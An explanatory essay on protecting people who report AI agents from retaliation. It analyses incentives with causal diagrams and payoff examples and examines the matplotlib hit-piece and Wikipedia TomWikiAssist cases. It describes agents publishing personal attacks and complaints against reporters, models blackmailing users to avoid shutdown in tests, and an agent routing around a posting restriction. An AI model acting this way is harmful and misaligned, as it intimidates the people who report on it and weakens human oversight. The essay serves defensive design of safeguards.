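# Keeping AI agents from identifying or reaching the people who report on them

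## Why an AI agent might act against a reporter, and what could stop it

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and an ordinary program carries them out. The model only produces text. When that text contains a command to search the web, edit a file or send an email, the program runs the command and adds the result to the model's context. The context is everything the model can read when it produces its next output: instructions, the conversation so far, retrieved files and stored notes from earlier sessions. The model then produces more text, and this repeats until the task ends. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on how people can interrupt such systems, points out that even output in which a model resists its own shutdown has no effect until the program executes it.

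Developers have been giving AI agents a wider range of tasks. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs an office shop and others that do personal errands with broad permissions. An agent with a search tool and an email account can look people up and write to them, including anyone who has complained about it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), a volunteer for the plotting library matplotlib says an agent published a personal attack on him in February 2026 after he rejected its code. He describes the attack as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

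### From report to correction

Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent has been inventing supplier quotes so that orders close faster. An employee notices and tells the compliance office. She is the reporter (a person who tells others about an AI agent's conduct), and the office is the intake (whoever receives a report first). Compliance staff check the quotes and pass the matter to the head of operations, who takes away the agent's authority to place orders. He is the decider (the person with the power to correct, restrict or shut down the reported agent).

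Real chains vary in how many people fill the roles. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, model a chain in which employees write to an outside auditor, who then picks an organisation to audit. They expect employees and contractors to see many of the risks of advanced AI before any regulator does, and they warn that the audit itself can reveal who made the report. In other cases one person fills every role, as when a volunteer who maintains a piece of software notices an agent's bad contribution and rejects it.

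Retaliation is an act against a reporter or decider that serves to stop a report, reverse a decision or deter later reports. These aims call for different acts at different times. To stop a report, the agent has to get to the reporter before she writes it, or at least while her word is still the only evidence. To reverse a decision, the agent usually has to put pressure on the decider. Lynch and colleagues recall earlier experiments in which models in staged scenarios blackmailed a user to avoid a shutdown. To deter later reports, the agent needs the reporter's colleagues to see what happens to her. This can work even long after the agent has lost the original dispute, because it doesn't depend on changing the outcome of that case.

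People who report on other people already face retaliation. In the thirty cases behind *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), between 57 and 67% of whistleblowers suffered it. Harassment was the most common form (27–37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%). Thirty case studies cannot give a rate for ordinary complaints. But harassment, unlike dismissal, doesn't require authority over the reporter. It requires little more than words, which a language model can generate in large quantities.

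A small model shows how retaliation changes a would-be reporter's calculation. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, studies reports inside British public hospitals. A reporter gains a benefit $B$ if management upholds the report, suffers a punishment $P$ if management declines it, and pays a personal cost $c$ either way. Silence yields zero. If $q$ is the chance that management upholds the report, then on these payoffs reporting beats silence when

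$$qB - (1-q)P > c.$$

If $B = 10$, $c = 1$, $P = 4$ and $q = 0.5$, the left side is 3, and the person reports. Raising the punishment to 10 lowers the left side to 0, so the person stays silent. A smear can also silence the person without any extra punishment. If $P$ stays at 4 but the smear lowers $q$ to 0.3, the left side is 0.2.

Smears of this sort are part of Ercole's model. Hospital colleagues build a file of complaints, incident reports and negative testimony that makes the reporter look vexatious to management. An AI agent that writes fluently and can file complaints could do the same. Ercole finds that colleagues who act alone can be deterred, because the file can be traced back to them. Once exposure is likely enough and the penalty severe enough, making a file stops being rational, however confident they are that it will work. This deterrent applies only partly to agents, which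 have no career or professional licence to lose. The penalty would have to reach the agent's operator or somehow figure in the objective the agent pursues.

### Four places to break the chain

With an anonymous reporting channel, an employee submits her report through a form that does not record who she is, so the people and software that handle it later have no name to pass on. But compliance staff may be unable to ask her a follow-up question.

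A company can also let compliance staff know a reporter's name while keeping the agent from getting it through the intake records. The company can store the complaint in a folder that the agent's searches do not cover, or use a filter to remove names before the agent reads anything.

Limiting whom the agent can contact reduces its reach, meaning its ability to affect a person through any action. The agent may still have the employee's name and address in its context, but the surrounding program blocks it from messaging her, posting about her in public or filing a complaint against her.

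The remaining design separates the people who report from the people who decide. Once compliance staff have confirmed for themselves that the quotes were invented, the employee who reported them has no further say in the outcome, so frightening or silencing her would not change the decision.

All four work outside the model, through software and office procedure. Instructing the model to leave reporters alone would be simpler, but the closest evidence, which concerns shutdown, is discouraging. *The Law of Stop* describes a test in which Schlatter and colleagues told models to allow themselves to be shut down. Most models resisted more often when the command was in the developer's standing instructions, which rank above the user's, than when it was in the user's message.

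### The incentive as a diagram

A causal influence diagram helps show which of these designs change what the agent stands to gain and which only obstruct it. The diagram represents a decision problem, with arrows for cause and effect. One node is the agent's decision, one or more are utility nodes, which hold the agent's score on its objective, and the rest are facts about the world. An arrow from a fact to the decision means that the agent knows that fact when it chooses. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) defines an agent as any system that optimises an objective in an environment, and uses these diagrams to find the "information and influence points" that need extra protection.

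For the purchasing agent, five nodes will do:

- the reporter's name;
- the agent's act (a message, a publication, a complaint, or nothing);
- whether the report stands;
- the decider's ruling;
- the agent's score, which counts orders closed.

The main path of arrows runs from the act to the report, then to the ruling, then to the score. Another arrow runs from the reporter's name to the report, because a threat works only if it reaches the person who filed the report. The act also has an arrow to the ruling, since the agent can write to the head of operations directly, and one to the score, since attempts take time. If the name is in the agent's context, a final arrow runs from the name to the act.

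A fact has value of information, a notion that goes back to Howard (1966), if the agent's best achievable expected score is strictly higher when it can see the fact than when it can't. The definition covers only facts that the agent's decision does not influence, such as the reporter's name. To pass the corresponding test on the graph, the fact must also carry information about a score the agent can affect, beyond what the agent already observes. If the context already holds a staff number that identifies the reporter, her name adds nothing, so a filter that removes the name but leaves the number does not protect her.

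For things that the agent can influence, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an instrumental control incentive. Take a variable $X$ and let it respond as though the agent had chosen some decision $d$, while everything else follows from what the agent actually chose. Write $U_{X_d}$ for the resulting utility. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, given what it observes, some $d$ makes

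$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

under every optimal policy. Roughly, the agent's influence on $X$ makes a difference to its score, quite apart from anything else the decision does. The graphical criterion is much simpler than the definition. A diagram admits such an incentive on $X$ exactly when a directed path runs from the decision, through $X$, to a utility node. If there is a path, some set of numbers produces the incentive, and if there is none, no numbers can.

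In the purchasing case, a person reports what the agent did, the report leads to a ruling, and the ruling affects the agent's score, so the agent can have an incentive to control both the report and the ruling.

Anonymity removes the arrow from the reporter's name to the agent's act, so the agent can't base what it does on who made the report. This is true whether the channel never took the name or a filter kept it out of the context. The path from the act to the agent's score doesn't use that arrow, so the agent has the same incentive to make the report collapse but can't target the reporter. It also gains from re-identification, which means working out who a person is after someone has removed the name. The value of information sets an upper limit on that gain.

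Limits on reach remove the arrow from the act to the report, so by the letter of the criterion the agent no longer has an instrumental control incentive on the report. It still has a motive in the everyday sense, because the arrows from report to ruling to score remain and it would gain from setting the report if it could. The 2021 paper calls this potential gain value of control. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program that would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation but has no way to bring it about. If the game had a move that forced resignation, a good program would play it. A limit on contact therefore has to cover every route, since one unguarded route restores the path from act to report. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, a project lead restricted an agent's posting rights after it had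 objected to an experiment, and the agent interfered with the experiment by another route. The researchers were searching for failures, so the case is evidence that this can happen but little evidence of how often.

Separating reporters from deciders instead removes the arrow from the report to the ruling, at least once the intake has its own evidence. If the employee then withdraws her report, the head of operations still has the invented quotes. In that one case, the agent gains nothing by pressing her to withdraw, even if it can reach her at will. But the direct arrow from the act to the ruling remains, so the decider is as exposed as before. A fuller diagram would also need a path from the act to later rulings through her colleagues' willingness to report. Separation leaves that path in place, so the act could still deter them from reporting.

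Designers can also change the agent's objective. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks, so it has an incentive to shift users' opinions towards whatever makes them click. Rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts removes that incentive. *MONA* (2025) applies the same path criterion to a training method that gives an action credit only for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. An agent trained this way has no control incentive beyond the current step, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has one over every later state and reward. The benefit of intimidation usually comes later, when a ruling changes or a colleague keeps quiet, so a MONA agent would earn no credit for it.

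Training can target an agent's motive for acting against a reporter. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained an older Claude model on conversations in which it advises people on ethical dilemmas. Its rate of misconduct in staged tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell from 22% to about zero. Training on scenarios that resembled the tests also lowered that rate but did not improve results on separate audits. The researchers say they cannot rule out harmful acts in situations outside their tests.

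All of this assumes that the agent is good at pursuing its objective, which may not be true of a language model. Kutasov and colleagues trace the blackmail largely to gaps in safety training, which let the model fall back on habits from its original training text and treat the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story. A model that plays the villain because that seems to fit the story might attack a reporter even when it has nothing to gain, and no diagram would predict that. As the 2021 paper acknowledges, the diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is. Measuring that requires numbers.

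### Five people who could have reported

Five employees had access to the invented quotes. Exactly one of them reported, and the agent has no evidence about which one. Silencing the reporter is worth 30 to the agent, in whatever units its objective uses. An attempt always works if it targets the reporter and achieves nothing otherwise, and the agent has to choose all its targets at once.

Without the name, each attempt has a one-in-five chance of hitting the reporter, so it gains the agent 6 on average. If each attempt also takes 10 off the agent's payoff, the agent loses 4 on average per attempt and does best by doing nothing. With the name, it makes one attempt and nets 20, so the name is worth 20. If each attempt takes off only 1, the agent without the name targets all five people. It is certain to hit the reporter and nets 25 after subtracting 5 for the attempts. With the name it would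 net 29, so the name is worth only 4.

| | Attempt costs 10 | Attempt costs 1 | Agent can reach nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain without the name | 0 (targets nobody) | 25 (targets all five) | 0 |
| Gain with the name | 20 | 29 | 0 |
| Worth of the name | 20 | 4 | 0 |

Anonymity works by making the agent waste attempts, so it protects less as the cost of each attempt falls. The break-even cost here is 6. Below that, learning the reporter's name only saves the agent four wasted attempts. A low value of information doesn't show that people are safe. The name is worthless when the agent can reach nobody, and everyone is then safe, but it is also nearly worthless when attempts cost 1, because the agent goes after all five people, four of whom never reported anything.

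Having more possible reporters helps, but not by much. With $N$ possible reporters, the break-even cost is $30/N$, so the reporter must be one of more than 30 people at a cost of 1, and one of more than 300 at a cost of 0.1. Few workplace problems have that many possible witnesses.

Feedback makes retaliation more profitable for the agent. If it can try people one at a time and stop when the report collapses, it needs three attempts on average instead of five, and the break-even cost per attempt rises from 6 to 10. At a cost of 1 per attempt, the agent nets 27, and knowing the reporter's name would add 2. An intake system that lets the agent see the status of an open complaint gives it this advantage.

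*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating one fraudulent email, tailored to its target from social media data, at 0.2 to 0.4 US cents, and below one cent even with the most expensive model setting. Someone or something still has to find the target, deliver the message and risk discovery, but tailoring the message used to be the expensive part. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, written when about two billion people used the internet, separates attacks whose cost hardly depends on the number of victims from attacks that take effort for each victim. An attacker of the second kind has to pick people of unusually high value and needs to be able to see who they are, so anonymity defeats this kind of attacker. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues argue that language models make it practical to tailor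 attacks to each user. They judged some of their own attacks still too expensive to scale widely, but expected this obstacle to shrink as models got cheaper.

When retaliation takes little effort, it also weakens an older protection, reporting as a group. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) analyses agreements that keep signatures secret until enough people have signed. These agreements rely on safety in numbers, which Cashman says might work because retaliation uses up attention, managerial time, investigative resources or political capital, and because a large group can document and publicise what happens to it. That protection is gone if the other side can punish each additional signer just as easily. A manager with a grudge has limited time, but an agent that can draft fifty complaints as quickly as one does not have that limit. Fifty targets comparing notes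 would still be harder to attack quietly than one.

Designers can make each attempt less worthwhile for the agent, and a limit on contact can help do this without being absolute. If a person must approve every message the agent sends to a new address, each attempt becomes slower and more likely to be discovered. In the example, this might raise the agent's loss per attempt from 1 to 10. The agent would still gain 20 overall if the reporter's name were in its context, and it would gain 25 if the name were hidden but the loss per attempt stayed at 1. With the name hidden and the loss raised to 10, it would gain nothing.

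## The matplotlib maintainer whom an agent attacked by name

People download matplotlib, a free plotting library for the Python programming language, about 130 million times a month. Volunteers called maintainers look after it on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes. Anyone with an account can propose a change by opening a pull request. A maintainer then merges the change into the library or closes the request, and GitHub publicly shows which account did so.

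On 10 February 2026, an AI agent under the name MJ Rathbun opened a pull request to matplotlib. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people use to run agents on their own computers, often with little supervision. The pull request replaced a slow array operation with a faster equivalent in three files. According to the agent's blog post *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the change cut the running time from 20.63 microseconds to 13.18, a saving of 36%.

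Scott Shambaugh, the maintainer who writes The Shamblog, closed the request. His reason, quoted by DeepakNess in *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer*, was that the agent's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and the issue (GitHub's word for a posted task or bug report) was "intended for human contributors".

Matplotlib required a person to take responsibility for any new code and to show that they understood it. It also reserved some easy tasks, labelled "good first issue", for newcomers, and this was one of them. Shambaugh had found the possible speed-up himself. He writes on The Shamblog that describing it for beginners took him longer than making the change would have, and that the teaching is wasted on an agent. Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026), a timeline of the case, records that another maintainer, Tim Hoffmann, gave the further reason that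 reviewers' time is scarce, so whoever runs an agent should check its code first.

In November 2025, Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* already told people not to post language-model output as comments. Matplotlib has since tightened the guide to bar agents from commenting or opening issues or pull requests. The guide now also says that maintainers will close AI-generated pull requests on good first issues.

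### The attack and the apology

About thirty minutes after the refusal, the agent commented on the thread with a link to a post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It had already looked up Shambaugh's GitHub profile and searched for his contributions to matplotlib. Rathbun recounts that the search found at least seven accepted performance improvements, one of them a 25% speed-up. The post accused Shambaugh of hypocrisy because his 25% speed-up had been accepted and the agent's 36% one had not. It attributed the refusal to insecurity and fear of competition. According to Longterm Wiki, the post also drew on his personal blog and hobby projects, and Shambaugh writes on The Shamblog that it presented invented details as fact.

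*Two Hours of War* went up the same day. It describes the attack under the heading "Counterattack" and lists "Research is weaponizable" among its lessons. As next steps, it proposes watching whether Shambaugh responds or "doubles down", and considering an appeal to the other maintainers.

Shambaugh replied on the thread that personal attacks like this would normally bring an immediate ban, but that he would hold off to see how an unprecedented situation developed. Later on 11 February the agent published a third post conceding that it had broken the project's code of conduct. It also apologised on the thread for its "inappropriate and personal" response. The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* reported that the agent was still submitting code to other projects after the apology. Shambaugh writes that the attack stayed online, although Longterm Wiki lists it as removed or renamed.

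The maintainers upheld the refusal. After further discussion, they decided that the speed-up varied too much from machine to machine to be worth having, so they would not have merged the code from anyone. But the agent's post persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimates on The Shamblog that a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog. This is his impression of the comments he happened to read, and he had an obvious stake in them. It still suggests that an attack can damage the person who made a decision even if it doesn't change the decision.

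### How far a person directed it

The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In the account that Shambaugh reproduces on The Shamblog, the operator calls the project a social experiment. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, to schedule its own work, and to blog often so that the operator could read about its progress without getting messages. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

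When the agent mentioned a comment on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. The operator says that after the agent passed on the angry reactions, the only guidance was that it "should act more professional".

The operator also released the agent's instruction file, SOUL.md, which OpenClaw loads into the model's context at the start of each session. The file calls the agent a "scientific programming God". It tells the agent to have strong opinions, to champion free speech, to push back when necessary, and not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". Its main limit is a coarsely worded rule against being unpleasant or leaking private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game".

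The file contains no instruction to attack anyone. Shambaugh is struck mainly by how ordinary it is, since it uses none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training. It also includes an invitation for the agent to rewrite it. The operator doesn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down were added, so the agent may have written some of the lines that provoked it.

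Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person posed as an AI. His best evidence for the first is the account's activity log. He writes on The Shamblog that the account worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack appeared eight hours in. He also says the research and the long posts came faster than a person could have produced them by hand.

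The log makes a human impostor unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against a single message from the operator in the eighth hour. In an interview for the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh says that someone could have steered the agent for part of the time but not throughout. The only public logs cover GitHub and don't show the operator's private messages. The denial comes from an anonymous person with a reason to play down their part, and the instruction file could be fabricated. But the agent apologized publicly and made no further attacks, which Shambaugh thinks would be odd if the operator had wanted to cause trouble.

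Shambaugh argues that whether the operator wanted the attack matters little to everyone else, because either way personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace. He connects the case to laboratory tests in 2025 in which, by his account, AI models produced threats against people who were about to shut them down. The operator's intent does matter a good deal to anyone designing safeguards, however, because some safeguards depend on the operator's cooperation.

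### Why nothing stood in the way

Shambaugh noticed the agent, judged its contribution and closed it. He handled the reporting, intake and decision himself, and his account name was on the refusal. The agent started its research with a command that contained little more than a request for a user profile and that account name. A second command listed his contributions to matplotlib.

Those contributions were public because open-source software is developed in public. Maintainers earn other programmers' trust through a visible record of accepted work, and a longer record gives more material to anyone looking for an inconsistency. Shambaugh had done more than most people to limit what a search could find. He had removed his details from data brokers, which collect and sell personal information, and had long been careful about what he posted under his own name, but these precautions could not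 hide his work on matplotlib.

A check before publication could still have stopped the attack, but the operator had not set one up. The agent posted to its blog by uploading a file to GitHub, which also hosted the site. It used the same GitHub command-line tool to submit code, look up Shambaugh, publish the attack and comment on the thread. Removing the tool would have ended the agent's work as a programmer, so a useful restriction would have had to allow some commands and block others. In practice, whether the refusal of its code led to a public attack depended only on the model's own output, which was shaped by a file containing instructions to push back.

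The episode also took the agent little effort. The refusal had a name on it, so the agent wasted no attempts on the wrong person, and by its own account it went from submitting the code to finishing the attack in about two hours.

### A refusal in the project's name

If matplotlib had closed the request from a shared account, with a standard notice that good first issues are for people, the agent's first lookup would have returned the project's profile rather than a person's. The charge of hypocrisy also depended on one person having done performance work and then refused someone else's. Against a whole project, the same post would have been a complaint about policy, which maintainers could have answered without defending anyone's character.

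An unsigned notice alone would not have hidden Shambaugh, because he had written the issue that the agent was responding to. The project would have had to post the issue from the shared account too. Even then, anyone can see who regularly merges code into matplotlib, and the group is small. An agent that needs half an hour for one attack could write one about each of them. A maintainer's writing style might also identify them, although a standard notice would reveal less of it than a personal reply.

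Written rules make unsigned refusals more practical, because the person who closes a request has less to explain. The Carpentries' *Generative AI Contributions Policy*, for example, bans contributions by agents and rejects AI-generated solutions to "good first issues". Somebody still has to judge whether AI produced a given contribution. Shambaugh could easily tell from the agent's website, but an operator who wanted to avoid the rule could leave that information out.

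If an open-source project sent unsigned refusals, it would mainly lose chances to teach newcomers. Matplotlib holds a monthly meeting where newcomers can get to know the people behind the account names, and core developers run a chat room where they help with first contributions. A beginner who gets a refusal from an unnamed account has nobody in particular to ask what went wrong. The project could send unsigned notices only to suspected agents, but then the whole loss would fall on the people it wrongly suspects. They would at least need a way to appeal to someone other than the maintainer who turned them down.

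Unsigned refusals also make it harder to notice a maintainer who treats contributors unfairly. Shambaugh argues on The Shamblog that honesty in public life depends on knowing who did what, and he wants rules that tie agents to the people who run them. In his case, the agent had his name and work history, but he had no idea who was running it.

### Names from search and from training data

Matplotlib could not have withheld Shambaugh's name from the agent's context, because it did not control software on someone else's computer. The operator could have used a program to replace account names with labels such as "maintainer A" before the model read anything. GitHub could have offered something similar to accounts it knew were agents. With these labels, the agent could still follow a discussion between several maintainers, but it could not properly credit earlier work or ask the right specialist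 for a review.

The filter would have to cover everything the agent reads. Filtering the notice of the refusal is easy, but the agent also asked GitHub for the pull request's comments and for the account that had merged it. If the agent had open web search, it could search for the refusal's wording and find the original page, which includes the name.

A chatbot had already used search to find out about someone who had exposed it. In February 2023 Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, published the confidential rules that Microsoft had given its Bing chatbot. When he later gave the chatbot his name and asked about himself, it searched the web, found that he had published the rules, and called him a threat. The chatbot could reply only in the conversation, so no one else saw the message until von Hagen shared it. Three years later MJ Rathbun could also look people up, and it had a blog and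 a GitHub account.

Names can also come from training data, the text a language model learns from before anyone uses it. Much of this text comes from the web, and a model retains some associations between people's names and what others have written about them. Kevin Roose, a technology journalist at *The New York Times*, wrote a widely read article in February 2023 about a disturbing conversation with the Bing chatbot. In 2024 he reported that chatbots, including ones from other companies, were hostile when people asked about him. He suspected that coverage of the Bing episode had taught them to associate his name with it. This is plausible, but he could not inspect the training data to check.

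A filter on incoming messages doesn't stop an agent from getting names through search results or training data. Search results reach the model by a separate route when the agent requests them. A name from training data can appear in the model's output without ever having been in its context. Training data has a cut-off date, so no model could have learned from it who closed a particular request that morning. But a model could well have learned who maintains matplotlib, which would give the agent a list of suspects after an unsigned refusal. To deal with names from training data, a designer has to check what leaves the agent as well as what enters it.

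Hiding facts about a person also doesn't stop a model from making things up about them. Shambaugh's blog blocks AI tools from reading it. When the news site Ars Technica covered the attack, its article attributed quotations to him that he had never written, and the site later admitted that AI had fabricated them. Shambaugh guesses on The Shamblog that the tool invented plausible quotations because it could not open his page.

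The attack can turn up in searches and in the training data of later models. Shambaugh worries that an employer's chatbot might find the post while reviewing a job application and describe him as prejudiced. Roose's experience makes this plausible, so one agent's post can affect how unrelated systems treat the same person.

### Approval before publication

If the agent had needed permission to publish, the attack would have stayed a draft until the operator read it. Requiring permission is the simplest change that could have prevented the harm, and the operator could have made it without matplotlib's help. The agent could still have written and tested code freely.

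Approval helps, however, only if the operator doesn't want the attack. Shambaugh put the odds that the agent acted alone at 75%. Otherwise, a person wanted the post to appear, and approval would not have stopped it. Even if the agent did act alone, an operator who usually told it not to ask might have approved drafts without reading them. The operator had set up the blog to avoid a stream of messages, and an approval queue would bring those messages back.

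A narrower rule would let the agent publish freely about code and require approval only for posts about people. That would mean fewer interruptions, but the software would have to recognise such posts reliably. A filter that looks for names would miss "the maintainer who closed my pull request", which identifies Shambaugh to anyone who follows the link.

The project could limit the agent's reach only on its own pages. Maintainers can block an account, and they eventually locked the thread, but neither step affects a blog elsewhere. Blocks are also easy to evade. Longterm Wiki records that the agent suggested reopening the request from a different account. GitHub could do more because it hosted both the project and the blog, but it would normally learn of an attack only after publication.

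Stricter controls on who may contribute would keep out some people along with the agents. In *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy*, Jake suggests that SciPy, another scientific Python library, should not accept AI-written code from first-time contributors. He worries about putting off valuable newcomers and admits that the rule would rely on people declaring their use of AI honestly.

Restrictions on publishing can also remove evidence. Much of what outsiders know about this case comes from the agent's own posts and its public activity on GitHub, so Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the account. An approval system would need to keep rejected drafts where someone other than the operator could examine them. Otherwise an agent could write repeated attacks without any outsider finding out.

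### One maintainer to flag, another to close

Matplotlib could also have split Shambaugh's role between two maintainers. One would privately flag a suspected agent without appearing on the thread, and the other would check the evidence and close the request. The second maintainer would be as exposed as Shambaugh was, with a name on the refusal and a public record attached to that name, so the split would protect only the first maintainer unless the refusal also went out in the project's name.

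Requiring several maintainers to agree before anyone reopens a refused request would do more to weaken the motive for shaming one of them, because doing so would achieve little. Matplotlib was already close to this in practice. Hoffmann defended the rule on the thread, and the maintainers decided about the speed-up together. The agent had no good reason to expect that pressure on Shambaugh alone would get its code accepted.

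The agent attacked the maintainer anyway, perhaps because it was instructed to be a fighter. *Two Hours of War* also lists aims that don't depend on the ruling, so dividing the decision doesn't affect them. They include creating a "permanent public record" and collecting incidents to argue for "AI contributor rights".

It also takes more of the maintainers' time, which the rule on AI contributions was meant to save. Two people would have to look at every suspected agent, including the many that go away quietly after a refusal. A large project like matplotlib might manage this for a few disputed cases. Many smaller libraries have only one maintainer, who has nobody to share the decision with.

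## The Wikipedia agent that complained about the editors who blocked it

Wikipedia already divides the work that Shambaugh did alone. Any volunteer editor can flag a suspicious edit, but only administrators, experienced volunteers with extra powers, can block an account. The warning, the discussion and the block all appear on public pages under the account names of the people responsible. In March 2026 an AI agent called TomWikiAssist went through this process, filed a complaint about one editor and wrote about three editors on its blog.

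### From a warning to a block

*TomWikiAssist*, a detailed account of the case in the newsletter The Wikipedian, dates the agent's first edits to the first week of March. The agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude. It edited pages about AI safety and long-term forecasting and wrote new articles, including "Constitutional AI", "Scalable Oversight" and "Long Bets". The newsletter calls "Long Bets" a competent summary that could pass a casual review but not an expert one.

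On 6 or 7 March, an editor called SecretSpectre posted a standard warning on the agent's talk page, the public page where editors write to an account. Editors use this warning for text that looks like a chatbot's work and may cite sources that don't exist. The agent replied that it was an AI and added a notice to its user page. SecretSpectre then told other editors, according to ForkLog's *AI Agent Protests Wikipedia Ban* (2026), a summary of 404 Media's original report, *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. Ilyas Lebleu, an administrator who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account.

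Lebleu blocked the agent for running a bot without approval. Wikipedia has allowed bots since 2002, but their operators must get permission first, and nobody had requested it for this one. The agent argued that the bot policy should not apply to it because an agent is more than a bot. *Entirety of Wikinews to be shut down* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026), an issue of Wikipedia's newspaper, says this was the first time editors had blocked a self-proclaimed AI agent. The broader ban on using language models to write articles came later, on 20 March.

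A few days after the block, Lebleu returned to the talk page, which blocked accounts can normally still use, and asked what the agent was for. The agent answered at length and volunteered its operator's full name. Lebleu also asked whether the operator had told it to edit Wikipedia. Another editor, Gurkubondinn, wanted the operator's GitHub and LinkedIn accounts, and posted text designed to make Claude-based agents stop responding.

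### The complaint and the blog posts

The agent then opened a section on its talk page about "Conduct concerns". It accused Gurkubondinn of incivility for calling it a "clanker", a slur for robots, and of harassment for trying to shut it down in the middle of a discussion. It also argued that asking who its operator was amounted to a personal attack on a private individual. Because its account was blocked, the agent couldn't post on the public noticeboard where editors normally take such disputes, so it asked any uninvolved editor to consider filing the complaint there. An administrator then took away its access to the talk page as well.

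The agent had already written about SecretSpectre's warning in *Being Flagged* (tom-assistant, 2026). On 12 March it published *The Interrogation* (tom-assistant, 2026), which names Lebleu and Gurkubondinn. The second post calls the block "Fair" but objects to the editors' later questions, which were about the agent and its operator and barely mentioned its edits.

The agent's operator, Bryan Jacobs, is chief technology officer of Covexent, which makes financial modelling software. ForkLog reports that he told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting and stopped checking closely after the first few. He told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience on Wikipedia, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026). Tom's Guide's *'I'm being censored'* goes further than his statement, saying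 that a person directed the posts. Jacobs called the editors' response an "overreaction". Al Jazeera's *روبوت يحرر الموسوعة.. صدمة ويكيبيديا تكشف مستقبل المعرفة*, an Arabic summary of a later interview, adds that he accepted full responsibility for the agent and partly regretted its effect on editors.

### What the divided roles protected

Even if the agent had frightened SecretSpectre into withdrawing the warning, the block would have stood, because by then Lebleu had the agent's admission that it was an AI, and anyone could check that it had no approval. The complaint against Gurkubondinn could not have lifted the block either. At most, it would have led to a warning or sanction for him.

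The agent never tested this protection. *Being Flagged* calls the warning reasonable and concedes that the agent should have disclosed from the start that it was an AI agent. Pressuring SecretSpectre would have failed, but nothing suggests that this is why the agent held back.

Lebleu, who made the decision, was more exposed, since an administrator who can impose a block can also lift it. But other administrators could see the same evidence, so frightening Lebleu would probably have led another one to step in. Larger groups make the more serious decisions, such as bans, which Wikipedia's banning policy leaves mainly to the community as a whole and an elected Arbitration Committee. Lebleu also proposed the stricter guideline on AI, but more than 40 editors took part in that discussion, according to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026).

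Dividing the roles among the editors did not hide who had done what. The agent wrote about all three in its posts, and an agent that wanted to deter later reporters could have found their account names, exact words and years of edits on public pages. Many editors use pseudonyms, which make it harder to reach them at home or at work. But an editor's standing on Wikipedia belongs to the account, so a smear against a pseudonym can still damage that standing.

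Editors kept reporting suspected agents. On 19 March they flagged a second one, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings, and an administrator blocked it. But one more report is weak evidence that no one was deterred, because a volunteer who sees a suspicious article and decides to stay out of it leaves no trace. In an interview quoted in Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026), Jacobs said some people seemed "quite disoriented and terrified" by his agent.

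### Why accuse anyone in public?

An accusation of using AI may well be wrong. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing cites a 2025 study in which heavy users of language models could tell whether AI had written an article about 90% of the time. The guide concludes that an expert who tags ten pages has probably made one mistake, but the number would be higher if AI-written pages are rare. Suppose AI wrote 10 of every 100 new pages, and a reviewer judges both kinds correctly 90% of the time. She would tag 9 of the 10 AI-written pages and 9 of the 90 human-written pages, so half of her accusations would be false.

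The accused therefore needs a chance to answer, and in this case the answer settled the matter within hours. A person in the same position could have explained where the text came from or shown earlier drafts. A false accusation still hurts when the accused can reply publicly. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a discussion among people who run online forums, one participant describes a Wikipedia author who had to deny using AI four times, and mentions reports that several editors left the German edition after unfair accusations. This is one critic's account, but people who feel wrongly accused would be worse off if they couldn't see the accusation.

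Bystanders can also catch a bad decision when the evidence is public. A 2023 copy of *Administrators' noticeboard/Incidents*, the page where editors take conduct disputes, includes a thread in which one editor accuses an article reviewer and others defend him. Anyone could look up the edits and judge for themselves. Readers could likewise find out that the administrator who blocked TomWikiAssist was also campaigning for a stricter rule on AI, and ask whether this had affected the block. It probably hadn't, since the missing approval was reason enough, but readers couldn't have judged that if the process had been secret.

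### Shielding the people who flag

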